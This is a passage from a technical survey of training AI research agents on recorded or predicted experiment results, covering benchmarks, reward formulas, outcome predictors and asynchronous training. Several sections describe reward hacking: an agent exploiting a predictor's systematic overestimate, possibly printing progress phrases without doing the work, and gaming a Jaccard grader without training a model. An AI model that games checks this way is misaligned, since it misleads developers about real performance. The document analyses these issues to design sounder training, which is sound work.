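A later table, NAS-Bench-201, covers 15,625 designs on three image datasets. It includes losses and accuracies for 200 passes over the data, according to *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022). *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) estimates that training one design on all three datasets takes about 6 GPU-hours, so training every design once would take roughly 95,000 GPU-hours. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) still uses both tables as test problems. When a family of designs is too large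 to train in full, builders can train a sample and fit a model that estimates results for the rest, which *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) calls a surrogate benchmark.

### Four decisions about training language models

*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Agents train in its environment, LLMConfig-Gym, to choose settings for expensive experiments.

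The environment uses recorded results from over a million GPU-hours of experiments, nearly all of them from other people's work. For *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 language models with different learning rates and batch sizes, using almost a million GPU-hours. The architecture results come from *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), and the data-mixture results come from 460 published fine-tuning runs. Guo and colleagues ran about 4,000 GPU-hours of experiments themselves for the task on reinforcement learning settings.

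| Task | What the agent chooses | Experiments for training | Experiments for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Width, depth and the make-up of each layer | Medium GPT-2-style model | Large GPT-2-style model |
| Pretraining | Learning rate and batch size | 60–537 million parameters, 2–8 billion tokens | 215–537 million parameters, 20–100 billion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning rate, batch size and a penalty for drifting from the original model | 3-billion-parameter model, 256 problems | Same model, 768 or 1,536 problems |
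| Data mixture | Shares of different instruction datasets | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |

The agent trains on experiments that use less compute and is tested on ones that use more. Guo and colleagues say the tests go up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens, but two of the pretraining tests they list use 80 and 100 billion tokens. In two of the four tasks, model size stays the same and only the amount of training data increases.

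A program uses a few commands to select a task, fix the circumstances (such as the model and dataset), list the permitted settings and submit one of them. The environment returns the score for that setting, sometimes with details such as the reward at each step of the recorded run. The agent reasons in text before each query and has between one and five queries per rollout. Its prompt also lists the best settings from experiments that used even less compute, so that the agent can look for a trend, such as larger models needing lower learning rates.

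The architecture scores are less direct than the others because the designs were not trained separately. *HW-GPT-Bench* reports scores for 10,000 sampled designs, each evaluated with weights taken from one large network that contains all the candidate designs. An agent that learns from these scores learns which designs do well with weights from the shared network.

### A reward that counts every query

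Guo and colleagues reward the agent for the quality of all its proposals in a rollout. With T queries, and "best" and "worst" standing for the best and worst scores in the table,

reward = −(T × best − sum of the agent's scores) ÷ (T × best − T × worst)

A rollout that repeats a setting or proposes an invalid one gets −1. Suppose the accuracies in a table run from 40% to 80%, and the agent has three queries.

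| Rollout | Accuracies found | Reward | Regret of best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 55%, 45% | −0.50 | 0 |
| B | 70%, 72%, 74% | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 80% three times, with the same setting | −1.00 | 0 |

For rollout A, the accuracies sum to 180. The best possible sum is 240 and the worst is 120, so the reward is −60 ÷ 120. Training favours rollout B, although A found the best setting. Guo and colleagues chose this reward so that an agent would not get full credit for one lucky guess, and it suits expensive experiments, where every poor choice wastes a run. Their tests instead measure regret, shown in the last column. Regret is the gap between the best setting found and the best possible, as a share of the full range, so lower is better.

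The reward depends on the best and worst results, which a builder using live experiments wouldn't know in advance. Guo and colleagues also used this knowledge to prepare rollouts for the agent to imitate. They had first tried reinforcement learning alone, but the agent often kept searching near a mediocre setting and made formatting errors in long rollouts. So they sampled 20 rollouts for each training example and kept those that reached the best setting. If none did, they took the most successful one, cut off its last one or two queries, told the model the right answer and had it write a new ending. The agent imitated the collected rollouts before reinforcement learning began, so some of the reasoning it copied came from a model that had been told the answer.

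Both training stages reduced average regret. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.247. Reinforcement learning alone reduced this to 0.190, imitation alone to 0.144, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning to 0.035. Reinforcement learning alone may well have done worse than imitation alone because of the tendency to get stuck. Formatting errors can't explain the difference, since reinforcement learning left the agent with slightly more successful queries (97.9% of those allowed, against 97.0% for imitation).

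An error in a long answer could also invalidate the whole rollout. For example, an agent describing a network layer by layer might list five values for a four-layer model. About 32% of rollouts scored −1 for such errors until Guo and colleagues began replacing each invalid answer with the valid setting whose text most resembled it.

### Gains over prompted models and optimisers

Guo and colleagues compared the trained agents, which had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with three much larger prompted models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini and o4-mini), random search, and three optimisers that learn from earlier experiments. The trained agents had the lowest average regret at every budget from one to five queries. On the architecture task, the 4-billion-parameter agent had a regret of about 0.01 with two or more queries, while every other method stayed above 0.2. On the pretraining and reinforcement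 learning tasks, the prompted models had regrets above 0.25 and the three optimisers had regrets above 0.3.

The lead over the optimisers may be smaller than this. In a separate test on the reinforcement learning task, Guo and colleagues varied the training experiments. When these matched the ones in the main comparison, the strongest optimiser, NAP, had a regret of about 0.08, against 0.02 for the agent. The agent's advantage was clearer when the training data was misleading. When the best settings in all the training experiments were the worst ones at test time, NAP's regret rose to about 0.43. The agent's regret also rose, but it stayed below NAP's.

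The agent also had fairly few options. The example prompts offer 20 architectures and 16 data mixtures, and the reinforcement learning task has 18 combinations of settings. Five different random guesses would include the best option 25%, 31% and 28% of the time, respectively.

Some of the agent's success may come from a simple rule: pick the middle option. In the architecture example that Guo and colleagues analyse, the untrained agent chose the smallest of three widths. After training, it chose the middle one for both the medium model and the large model, which had a different set of three widths. They interpret this as learning to balance quality against the computation required, but the simple rule would have led to the same choices.

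For pretraining, an existing formula is a strong competitor. Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted these rules to their runs, with N as the number of parameters and D as the number of training tokens:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

The fit excluded runs of a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At that size, the formula's settings came within 0.09% of the lowest loss in a grid of 120 runs. For one of the agent's tests, with 537 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 216 sequences. The trained agent chose 0.00195 and 128, and its loss was 0.67% lower than the untrained agent's. Guo and colleagues did not include the formula in their comparison. Including it would have shown whether the agent had learned anything the formula couldn't provide,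 although the formula would have had an unfair advantage if the fit used some of the test runs.

They also estimate how much compute the agent saves. They add the GPU-hours used by the low-compute training experiments to those used by the agent's later tests, then compare the total with the GPU-hours that a prompted model or Optuna, a standard optimiser, would need to match the agent's results from scratch. Across 30 new tasks, the agent's approach would use 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours. This figure is extrapolated from a handful of tests and assumes that average compute use and savings stay the same.

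Collecting cheap runs saves money only if they cost less in total than the expensive runs they replace. Suppose the training data consists of nine grids of 120 cheap runs, or 1,080 runs in total. If the agent saves 10 expensive runs on each new task, and each of those costs as much as 10 cheap ones, the total savings exceed the cost of the training data from the eleventh task onwards.

### How many rollouts pay for a table

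During training, a table pays for itself much sooner. If the live runs would cost about as much as the recorded ones,

break-even number of rollouts = runs in the table ÷ queries per rollout

| Table | Runs | Break-even with five queries per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| One reinforcement learning grid in LLMConfig-Gym | 18 | 4 rollouts |
| One full pretraining grid | 120 | 24 rollouts |
| All the models that Li, Zheng and colleagues trained | 3,700 | 740 rollouts |

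A full pretraining grid would therefore pay for itself after three groups of eight rollouts. The larger collection averaged about 270 GPU-hours per model, so a rollout with five live runs of that size would use 1,350 GPU-hours, or about $4,700 at the $3.49 per GPU-hour used earlier. Guo and colleagues list training settings that imply 256 rollouts per update, so even the larger collection would pay for itself within three updates. Their training experiments were smaller than average, but running them live would still have far exceeded the budget of a project that trained its agents on four GPUs.

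A small grid can also be worth recording when each run is expensive. *LLMZero* (2026) lists eight reinforcement learning runs for one search task, which together took about 4,900 GPU-hours, or $17,100. One group of eight rollouts, each with five live runs, would take about 24,500 GPU-hours, or $86,000.

An exhaustive table of results is harder to justify when agents make few queries. A full-length run in *NAS-Bench-101* took about 2,000 seconds, so a table would save an agent that makes five queries under three hours of training per rollout. At that rate, it would take over 300,000 rollouts to save the 100 TPU-years used to build the table. The table was worthwhile for *NAS-Bench-101* because each search had a budget of up to 115 TPU-days.

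Repeating runs takes more compute, but the scores in a table of single runs can be due to luck. Among the eight runs in *LLMZero*, the one with the highest validation score, 0.408, tied for the lowest test score, 0.372. An agent rewarded on that validation score would learn to prefer one of the two settings that did worst on the test. Three runs per setting would triple the break-even point, but the environment could then return one of the three results at random, as *NAS-Bench-101* does.

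A builder could also start with an empty table, run each experiment the first time an agent proposes it, and save the result. This never takes more runs than filling the full grid in advance or running every proposed experiment live, but early rollouts are slow, and the best and worst scores aren't known until the table is complete. Laboratories may already have much of the data, because they run such grids to choose their own settings. But their records may contain few bad settings, and an agent needs some to learn what to avoid.

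### What an agent can't learn from a table

The agent in LLMConfig-Gym writes no code, so it gets no practice at fixing a crashed run, noticing a faulty data loader or implementing a new method. Lookup tables can therefore complement coding tasks but can't replace them.

An agent also can't try anything outside the table. If it proposed a new optimiser, the environment would treat the proposal as an error or replace it with the nearest listed setting. Even a very large table has this limit. The best of the 423,000 networks in *NAS-Bench-101* reached 94.32% accuracy, below the best published results of the time, partly because the table excluded more complex designs.

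Recorded results can become outdated as training methods change. Li, Zheng and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser and ended every run at the same very low learning rate. When they instead ended at a tenth of the peak rate, a common choice, the best peak rate was lower. An agent trained on the original table would therefore set the peak rate too high under the other schedule. Some findings are less sensitive to changes in training. Settings from their formula gave losses within 0.25% of the lowest on three other mixtures of training data, and Ying and colleagues found, on a related set of small networks, that tuning the training settings separately for each design barely changed the ranking of the designs (a correlation of 0.92).

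A fixed table is also easy to memorise. The reinforcement learning task has four training experiments with 18 settings each, or 72 results. If all 256 rollouts in an update used this task and made five queries each, the agent would see each result about 18 times on average. Testing on larger experiments shows whether the agent has only memorised the answers. Guo and colleagues also removed dataset names from the prompts in case the model had read about the experiments before. More variety would need more tables, and each new large-scale table would again need the compute to run its experiments.

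An agent could learn when to distrust a small experiment from tables that cover several scales. In *NAS-Bench-101*, the rankings of the top 10% of designs after 36 and 108 epochs had a correlation of only 0.365. If the environment deducted each recorded run's original training time from the agent's time budget, the agent would have to decide when a longer run is worth the time.

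## Answering from predicted experiment results

An outcome predictor is a model that estimates an experiment's results without running it. Unlike a lookup table, it can cover programs nobody has run, but its estimates can be wrong. Many researchers call such a predictor a world model, a term from reinforcement learning for a model of how actions change an agent's surroundings.

The simplest predictors only predict which of two programs will do better. Others have the harder task of predicting a program's score, or even everything it would print.

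### Picking the better of two programs

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested whether ordinary language models can pick the better of two programs. They took 895 programs that agents had written for 26 MLE-bench competitions, paired those written for the same competition, and dropped ambiguous pairs, which left 18,438. The model is given the task, both programs and a short report on the data, and it outputs a predicted winner and its confidence. GPT-5.1 writes a script that summarises the data, a person checks the output, and GPT-5.1 then writes the report from it, for example warning that only 8.5% of the examples are positive.

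DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the more complex program scored 50.8%. Even when both programs were run, the one with the better validation score had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs, so DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was about halfway between chance and the accuracy of real runs.

The predictions were less accurate for longer lists. With five programs, the model put the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was about 0.23. This matters for reinforcement learning, which compares groups of rollouts.

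Zheng and colleagues used the predictor in ForeAgent, an agent based on the AIDE scaffold. To improve a program, ForeAgent writes ten candidates. The predictor compares them in pairs, using a confidence threshold of 0.7, and the agent runs only the winner. The real result then guides the next round. Zheng and colleagues report that, on five competitions with a 12-hour limit, ForeAgent reached its best performance in a sixth of the time AIDE needed, and the share of human entrants it beat was 6% higher. Five competitions are too few to show how general the speed-up is.

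*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller speed-up in a larger test. The method also ranks candidates, because language models had been unreliable at forecasting scores in early trials. At each step the agent writes 15 candidates, a language model compares them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner runs. The test covered 20 research tasks, with ten 24-hour attempts per task on one GPU. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the average score rose from 0.684 without the predictor to 0.711 with it. The score reached 0.729 when the predictor could first run small pilot experiments, even though these took some of the agent's time. Both versions matched the final score of the agent without a predictor in about 15 hours.

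Foster and colleagues also measured how much a better predictor could add. They ran all 15 candidates at each step, kept the one with the best validation score, and counted only that candidate's running time toward the agent's total. The average was 0.748, so the version with pilot experiments had achieved about 70% of the possible gain over the unguided agent.

### Predicting everything a program prints

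A ranking doesn't tell an agent why a program will fail. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the output itself. The model reads the program, the installed packages and their versions, an overview of the data, and the time limit. It then writes four fields:

1. the type of error, or none
2. the text the program would print, including training logs and error messages
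3. the validation score
4. whether the program would write a submission file

The agent can use a predicted error message to fix a bug before running anything.

The training data came from 497,056 programs that AIDE had run on 17 competitions, using five language models to write the code. More than half of the programs crashed and another 7% ran out of time. Ko and colleagues kept these failures because a search produces many broken programs. A predictor trained only on successful programs would be least accurate on the broken ones, for which the agent most needs accurate predictions.

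They tested MLE-World on 1,700 other programs. A language model judged whether the predicted text matched the real output.

| Field | MLE-World | Best prompted model | Copying the most similar training program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text | 77.9% | 41.1% | 28.0% |
| Type of error | 86.4% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
| Validation score within 5% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 55.6% |

The validation scores are less impressive than they look. Guessing the typical score for the task, without reading the program, came within 5% in 55.2% of cases. The prompted models couldn't do this because they had no examples from these competitions. A prediction within 5% may also fail to distinguish two good programs, because their scores can differ by less than that.

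The test programs came from the same 17 competitions as the training programs, although Ko and colleagues removed near-duplicates. On three competitions left out of training, MLE-World matched the printed text only 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the best prompted model. This seriously limits its use for training agents on many different tasks. The training data averages about 29,000 programs per competition, so covering 1,000 tasks at that rate would take 29 million runs, though a larger predictor might need fewer if it generalised better.

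Programs that run out of time were the hardest to predict, with a match rate of 46%. The predictor has to estimate the running time from the model's size, the amount of data and the number of passes over it. These mistakes waste a lot of time, because a program that unexpectedly times out uses the full time limit and produces no result.

### When to run the program anyway

MLE-World also outputs a confidence score, which is the probability it assigns to its predicted type of error. In Ko and colleagues' setup, the agent runs the program if confidence is below a threshold and otherwise accepts the predicted output. But regardless of confidence, the agent always runs a program with a new best predicted score and never runs one that MLE-World predicts will time out.

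They tested five ways of using the predictions, with three 12-hour attempts at each competition. The agent wrote four candidates per step. Without MLE-World, it beat an average of 45.4% of human entrants. With MLE-World but no gate, it beat an average of 47.1% to 52.1%, depending on how the predictions were used. The largest gain, 6.7 points, had a standard error of 2.5.

The gate cut the time spent running programs by another 30–40%. The best average, 55.4%, came from a method that revises each candidate using the predicted output of the previous one. The gate reduced that method's running time from 8.3 to 5.7 hours per attempt and raised its average by 4.1 points, but the standard error was 6.4, so the gate may not have improved the results. The comparison with the unguided agent is also uneven, because Ko and colleagues gave only the guided agent the benefit of half a million earlier runs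 on the same competitions.

The break-even rule for lookup tables gives a rough estimate of when recording these runs would save compute in training. If each rollout runs 20 programs, 497,056 recorded runs equal about 25,000 rollouts, or 3,100 groups of eight. A laboratory that already trains agents by running their programs would collect such records anyway.

### Larger experiments and research ideas

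Predictions would save more on experiments that take days than on competition programs, which often finish in minutes. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments that averaged about 65 GPU-hours each. The experiments covered pretraining, post-training and ways to make a finished model run faster. For each one, Claude Opus 5 read a description of the starting system and a proposed change, then predicted the gain.

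Without past results in the prompt, the model's predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real ones across five research settings. Adding earlier experiments from the same setting raised this to 0.77. Records from other settings also helped, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 on five pretraining set-ups, even with no results from the set-up being predicted.

Past results mattered more than the choice of language model. In a comparison of 13 models on one pretraining set-up, the worst model with past results did slightly better than the best model without them. Laboratories' private archives would therefore be useful here too, but past results are scarcest where runs need the most compute. Experiments on reinforcement learning for coding averaged about 407 GPU-hours each, and the correlation was 0.62 with only 34 past results in the prompt.

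Predicting from an idea alone is harder because the implementation may matter as much as the idea. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can predict which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. It reports that frontier models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance without special training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on leaderboard results can match or beat frontier models. It suggests using such predictors to reward agents but doesn't test this. Leaderboards mostly contain ideas that worked well enough to publish, so they may be a poor source of examples of failure.

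### Training an agent on predicted results

ForeAgent and MLE-World help an agent search for a good program after training. Neither paper shows that an agent improves through reinforcement learning on predicted results, and Zheng and colleagues leave this to future work. Both agents base their final choice on real runs, which limits the damage from a bad prediction, but if predictions supplied the training reward, a bad one would change the agent's weights.

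*DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) trains an agent partly on predicted results. Its environment first estimates whether a piece of code will run quickly, and runs it if so. Otherwise, or if the run exceeds its time limit, a simulator predicts the result. The simulator is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 8,000 examples.

The agent was another 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yang and colleagues trained it for ten updates on 105 tasks from *MLE-Dojo*, then tested it three times on each of 21 competitions.

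| Feedback during training | Medals in 63 attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3 | 13.8 |
| Real execution | 7 | 18.1 |
| DSWorld | 6 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as simulator | 1 | 10.9 |

Training with DSWorld worked almost as well as training with real execution, although the medal counts are small. The agent trained with a prompted DeepSeek model as the simulator did worse than the untrained agent, so training with a poor simulator can be worse than not training at all.

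DSWorld probably helped mainly by teaching the agent to write code that runs. Its predictions of whether code would succeed were correct 95% of the time, but on a sample of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons it picked the better program only 51.8% of the time. That is barely better than guessing, so the agent couldn't learn much from its feedback about choosing better methods. Yang and colleagues report similar results on a second benchmark, DA-Code, but some of the simulator's training examples came from DA-Code tasks, so this was not an independent test.

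It is also unclear how much time DSWorld saved. Yang and colleagues claim that training with it was about 14 times faster than with real execution, but their results table lists 277 minutes for DSWorld, 335 for real execution and 3,854 for DeepSeek. The last two figures may be swapped, since real execution was usually the slowest option in their search tests. If the table is correct, DSWorld cut training time by only 17% compared with real execution.

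Stronger evidence comes from agents that do other kinds of work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a simulator trained on more than 10 million records of agents using terminals, websites, phones and other software. The team used it to create 4,000 simulated environments for everyday digital work, such as scheduling and sorting email. Reinforcement learning in these environments raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the first score rose by only 1.3 points and the second didn't improve.

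The simulator also needed detailed instructions. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, training in a simulation without them lowered the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the instructions described the software's hidden state and specified when the simulator should return errors or incomplete results.

In another experiment, the Qwen team compared training on a simulated search engine with training on a real one. They told the simulator to leave full answers out of its search summaries. Over the first 60 updates, the agent trained on the simulator reached a score of 50.3, against 45.6 for the one trained on the real search engine. It also went from opening 2.5 full pages per rollout to 4.0, while the other agent dropped to 1.5. The team chose the simulator's quirk to teach this useful habit, but an accidental quirk could teach a bad one.

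These results show that training on predictions can work, but none of the tasks involved long machine learning experiments. An agent can still practise searching when a simulated search engine invents a plausible page about a fictional company, but it learns something false about optimisers if a simulated training run gets the effect of a new optimiser wrong.

### Random errors and systematic errors

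Whether a predictor is safe to train on depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as how many. Suppose an agent can take three approaches to a task, A, B and C. One predictor makes random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Another makes no random errors but always overestimates C's score by 15 points.

| Approach | Share of rollouts before training | True accuracy | Average prediction with random errors | Prediction with systematic error |
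|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 45% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| C | 10% | 70% | 70% | 85% |

The predictor with random errors prefers A to B in only 61% of single comparisons, about the same accuracy as DeepSeek in Zheng and colleagues' test. But the errors average out. With 100 rollouts of each approach, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

10 × √(2/100) ≈ 1.4 points

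The true difference is 4 points, so A comes out ahead 99.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning combines many comparisons in a similar way, so over many updates the agent still moves towards A.

However, averaging out the predictor's errors takes more rollouts. If real scores for the same approach have a standard deviation of 2 points, their variance is 4. Adding the predictor's errors raises the variance to 104, so the same precision takes 26 times as many rollouts. The agent still has to generate the text for all of them, so a noisy predictor saves money only if running the code made up nearly all of the original cost.

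The systematic error doesn't average out over more rollouts. They only make C's apparent advantage clearer, so training makes the agent choose C more often. If the agent ends up always using C, its average predicted accuracy rises from 78.7% to 85%, while its true accuracy falls from 77.2% to 70%. This is reward hacking through a flaw in the predictor, which the agent can exploit without knowing about it.

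An ordinary accuracy test could miss this problem. Before training, when two rollouts use different approaches, the predictor with the systematic error picks the better one 69% of the time, compared with 64% for the predictor with random errors. The systematic error affects few comparisons at first because C is rare, but training makes C common. A predictor that is highly accurate on programs from earlier agents, such as those Ko and colleagues used for their test, may therefore become less accurate as the agent changes.

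Wang and colleagues give an example of a systematic error. One of their baselines predicted the result of a change by averaging the results of similar past experiments. It predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a small language model by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere. But this model's training code already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Claude, without any past results, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035. Across all the changes tested on that model, the baseline's rankings had a correlation of −0.17 with the actual rankings, so an agent trained on the baseline's rankings would probably have learned to prefer worse changes.

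An agent can learn to exploit even those prediction errors that look random. A predictor usually gives much the same answer each time it is run on the same program, so its error on that program barely changes. If training repeats a small set of tasks many times, the agent may find the programs that the predictor overrates.

### Checking predictions with real runs

Some real runs are therefore still necessary. A confidence gate can miss systematic errors because the predictor may be confident when it makes them. MLE-World's rule of always running a program with a new best predicted score is more useful here, because an overrated program is likely to get such a score.

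For training, a builder could predict the results of intermediate experiments and run only the final submission. On SandMLE's seed tasks, this would cut the execution time for 64 rollouts of 20 runs each from about 70 hours to 3.5. The reward would come from a real result, but wrong predictions could still mislead the agent or teach it to trust bad feedback.

The builder could check the predictor with less compute by running a random sample of submissions, including some from every common approach. In the example above, real runs of C would average 70% instead of the predicted 85%, and the builder could subtract the difference from predictions for C or retrain the predictor. The builder would have to keep sampling throughout training, because each update can lead the agent to write programs unlike those the predictor learned from.

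## Training on attempts that take hours

On-policy training updates a model only on rollouts from its current version, so each update has to wait for a new set of rollouts to finish. If the rollouts take eight hours, 200 updates take

200 × 8 hours = 1,600 hours, or about 67 days

With five-minute rollouts, the same 200 updates take about 17 hours. Both figures leave out the time for the updates themselves.

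Extra GPUs can run more rollouts in parallel, which makes each update more reliable, but the 200 rounds still have to run one after another. More GPUs shorten a round only if they speed up the experiments inside each rollout. SandMLE can stay on-policy because its experiments are tiny, but developers who want to keep long experiments have to give up something else.

Waiting for the slowest rollout in each batch also wastes hardware. Suppose 95% of rollouts finish in two hours and 5% run to the eight-hour limit. In a batch of 64, the chance that at least one reaches the limit is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%, so nearly every update takes eight hours. The average rollout lasts 2.3 hours, so a GPU reserved for each one sits idle about 70% of the time.

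### Updating while rollouts are still running

In asynchronous training, some machines run rollouts continuously while others update the model whenever enough rollouts have finished. Suppose training takes 200 updates, each using 64 eight-hour rollouts, with one GPU per rollout. The rollouts take 102,400 GPU-hours whether training is asynchronous or on-policy. On-policy training can use only 64 GPUs at a time, so it takes 67 days. Asynchronous training could spread the same work over 1,024 GPUs and finish in about four and a half days. But the model would then change every half hour, so by the time a rollout was scored, the model that produced it would be 16 versions old.

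An action that was a good choice for the old model may not be one for the new model. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, partly corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by a ratio:

ratio = probability of the action under the current model ÷ probability under the model that took it

It also limits how much the ratio can affect an update. With a typical limit of 1.2, an old rollout can't make a good action any more likely once its probability has risen by 20%. The older the data, the more actions reach such limits, and the less the model learns from the hours spent collecting that data.

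Another option is to pause unfinished rollouts at each update, load the new weights and let them continue. Later actions come from newer versions of the model, but the early ones still come from older versions, and the trainer has to record which version took each action. This could work well for research agents because they can spend most of their time waiting for jobs, as those in *Athanor* did. A trainer could change an agent's weights during a wait without interrupting the job.

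The simplest remedy for slow rollouts is to cut them off, but this biases training against long experiments. With a four-hour limit, a six-hour experiment that would have worked never earns a reward. If the trainer scores unfinished rollouts as failures, the agent learns to avoid such experiments. Discarding unfinished rollouts removes that penalty, but the agent is still rewarded only for faster approaches.

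Scoring unfinished work early can also produce the wrong ranking. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared their research system with three others on four long programming tasks. Their system trailed the best competitor on every task after a quarter of the token budget but led on all four by the end. An early cut-off would have rewarded an approach that eventually lost, though they ran each system only once per task.

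### Why fast programs dominate

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) give the fullest account of this bias in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They trained a small language model to write programs for Kaggle competitions. In one competition, the program had to predict whether someone who asked for a free pizza online would get one. As training went on, the agent wrote faster and faster programs, until it settled on logistic regression, which took less than a second and scored 0.64. A random forest scored 0.65 but took longer.

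Their explanation starts with how many programs of each kind finish. Suppose the share of machine time spent on an approach equals the probability that the agent chooses it. In a period T, the number of finished programs is then

number finished = probability × T ÷ duration

Each finished program contributes to the update in proportion to its advantage. A fast approach therefore has more influence simply because more of its programs finish. If the trainer multiplies each contribution by the program's duration, the two durations cancel:

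(probability × T ÷ duration) × duration × advantage = probability × T × advantage

For example, suppose the agent chooses a one-minute program and a 60-minute program equally often, and each gets five hours of machine time. Both do better than the agent's average program, but the 60-minute one does best.

| Program | Number finished | Advantage of each | Total influence, unweighted | Total influence, weighted by duration |
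|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | +0.2 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 minutes | 5 | +0.6 | 3 | 180 |

Without weighting, the fast program has 20 times as much influence as the slow one. Weighting gives the slow program three times as much influence as the fast one, which matches its larger advantage. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each duration by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

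Weighting makes the result noisier because a few slow programs count for so much. If each slow program's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total of 180 has a standard deviation of 60 × √5 × 0.5, or about 67.

The calculation also depends on how the system shares out machine time. If each machine instead finishes its current program before requesting another, ten hours of work produces about ten programs of each kind. The mix of finished programs already matches how often the agent chose each kind, so weighting by duration would give the slow ones 60 times too much influence. The fast ones still finish earlier, so they dominate the first few updates.

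Yang and colleagues' published algorithm starts more programs than it needs and updates the model once a full batch has finished. Suppose it starts 256 programs for a batch of 128, and half take one minute while the rest take 60. The fast programs fill the batch after a minute. If the system then drops the slow ones, weighting can't help, because none are left to weight. It would be safer to record how many programs of each duration start and how many enter an update, then weight by the ratio between the two.

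Weighting by duration improved the best solutions by a modest 3.85% on average. In one example, the agent without weighting settled on logistic regression and scored 0.62, while the agent with weighting found a slower method, gradient boosting, and scored 0.67. Running times still fell during training, partly because many of the best programs were fast.

A builder could use both the weighting and the time penalty that Tian and Yang subtract from each score. The penalty makes the agent prefer faster programs, while the weighting is meant to remove an unintended preference.

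### Partial credit through print statements

Most of the small model's early programs failed, and the grader gave the same score to a program that couldn't load the data as to one that saved its predictions in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues therefore had a second copy of the model, which they did not train, insert up to seven print statements into each program. The statements reported steps such as loading the data, defining a model and predicting the test labels, and a script searched the program's output for the expected phrases.

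A program that fails completely scores −10, and each phrase adds 0.1. One that crashes after importing its packages and loading the data therefore scores −9.8. A program with a valid submission gets the grader's score instead, usually between −1 and 1. This is much higher than any score a program can reach through partial credit, so the agent gains little by collecting phrases without finishing the task.

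If the agent inserted the statements itself, it could learn to print "trained model" without training anything. Having an untrained copy of the agent insert them makes this less likely, but the agent could still write the expected phrases into its own code. Partial credit improved the best solutions by an average of 22%. Without it, runs more often failed to produce even one valid submission, which left the agent with nothing to learn from.

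In another competition, the agent found a way to avoid machine learning altogether. The task was to pick out the part of a tweet that expresses its sentiment. The grader used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The agent coded this formula and, for each tweet in the test set, chose the word with the highest similarity to the whole tweet.

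Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited feedback. Partial credit helps only indirectly, because a valid submission gets the grader's score whether or not the program trained a model. The shortcut stays attractive until the agent finds a program that scores higher. If a builder wants to require a trained model, the grader has to check for one.

### A small model against Claude

Yang and colleagues compared their trained model, Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024 that worked in the AIDE scaffold without further training. On 12 competitions from MLE-bench, the small model did better on eight and worse on three, and Claude produced no valid submission on the remaining one. The small model's average improvement over Claude was 22%, but results ranged from a 72% lower error on classifying leaves to a 35% lower score on matching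 patent phrases.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each competition and tested it on that same competition. Training each copy took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. The grader's score on the held-out data was both the training reward and the final test score. They also reported the best of 128 programs by that score, whereas AIDE normally chooses a program by its own validation score.

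The number of programs to choose from made a difference in the pizza competition, where the best of eight scored 0.621, slightly below Claude's 0.627, and the best of 64 scored 0.663. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can be a good way to search for a solution to one problem, but not that the agent learned skills it could use on others.

These rollouts were also short. The agent wrote a single program of up to 1,024 tokens, and in half the prompts it revised an earlier program instead of starting from scratch. Including revisions improved results on 10 of the 12 competitions, with an average gain of 8%.

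### Rewarding one step at a time

Two other projects trained agents on single steps and then tested them on longer attempts at new tasks. For *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) first collected about 10,000 attempts by a GPT-4o-mini agent at nine machine learning tasks, with a limit of 15 steps and 30 minutes per attempt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate these attempts, then took 10,000 intermediate points from them for reinforcement learning. At each point, the model was given the history so far, took one action and received an immediate reward.

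| Result of the action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid action or error | −1 |
| Valid action that doesn't edit code, or a problem such as running out of memory | 0 |
| Edit that runs successfully | Change in score ÷ (best human score − starting score) |

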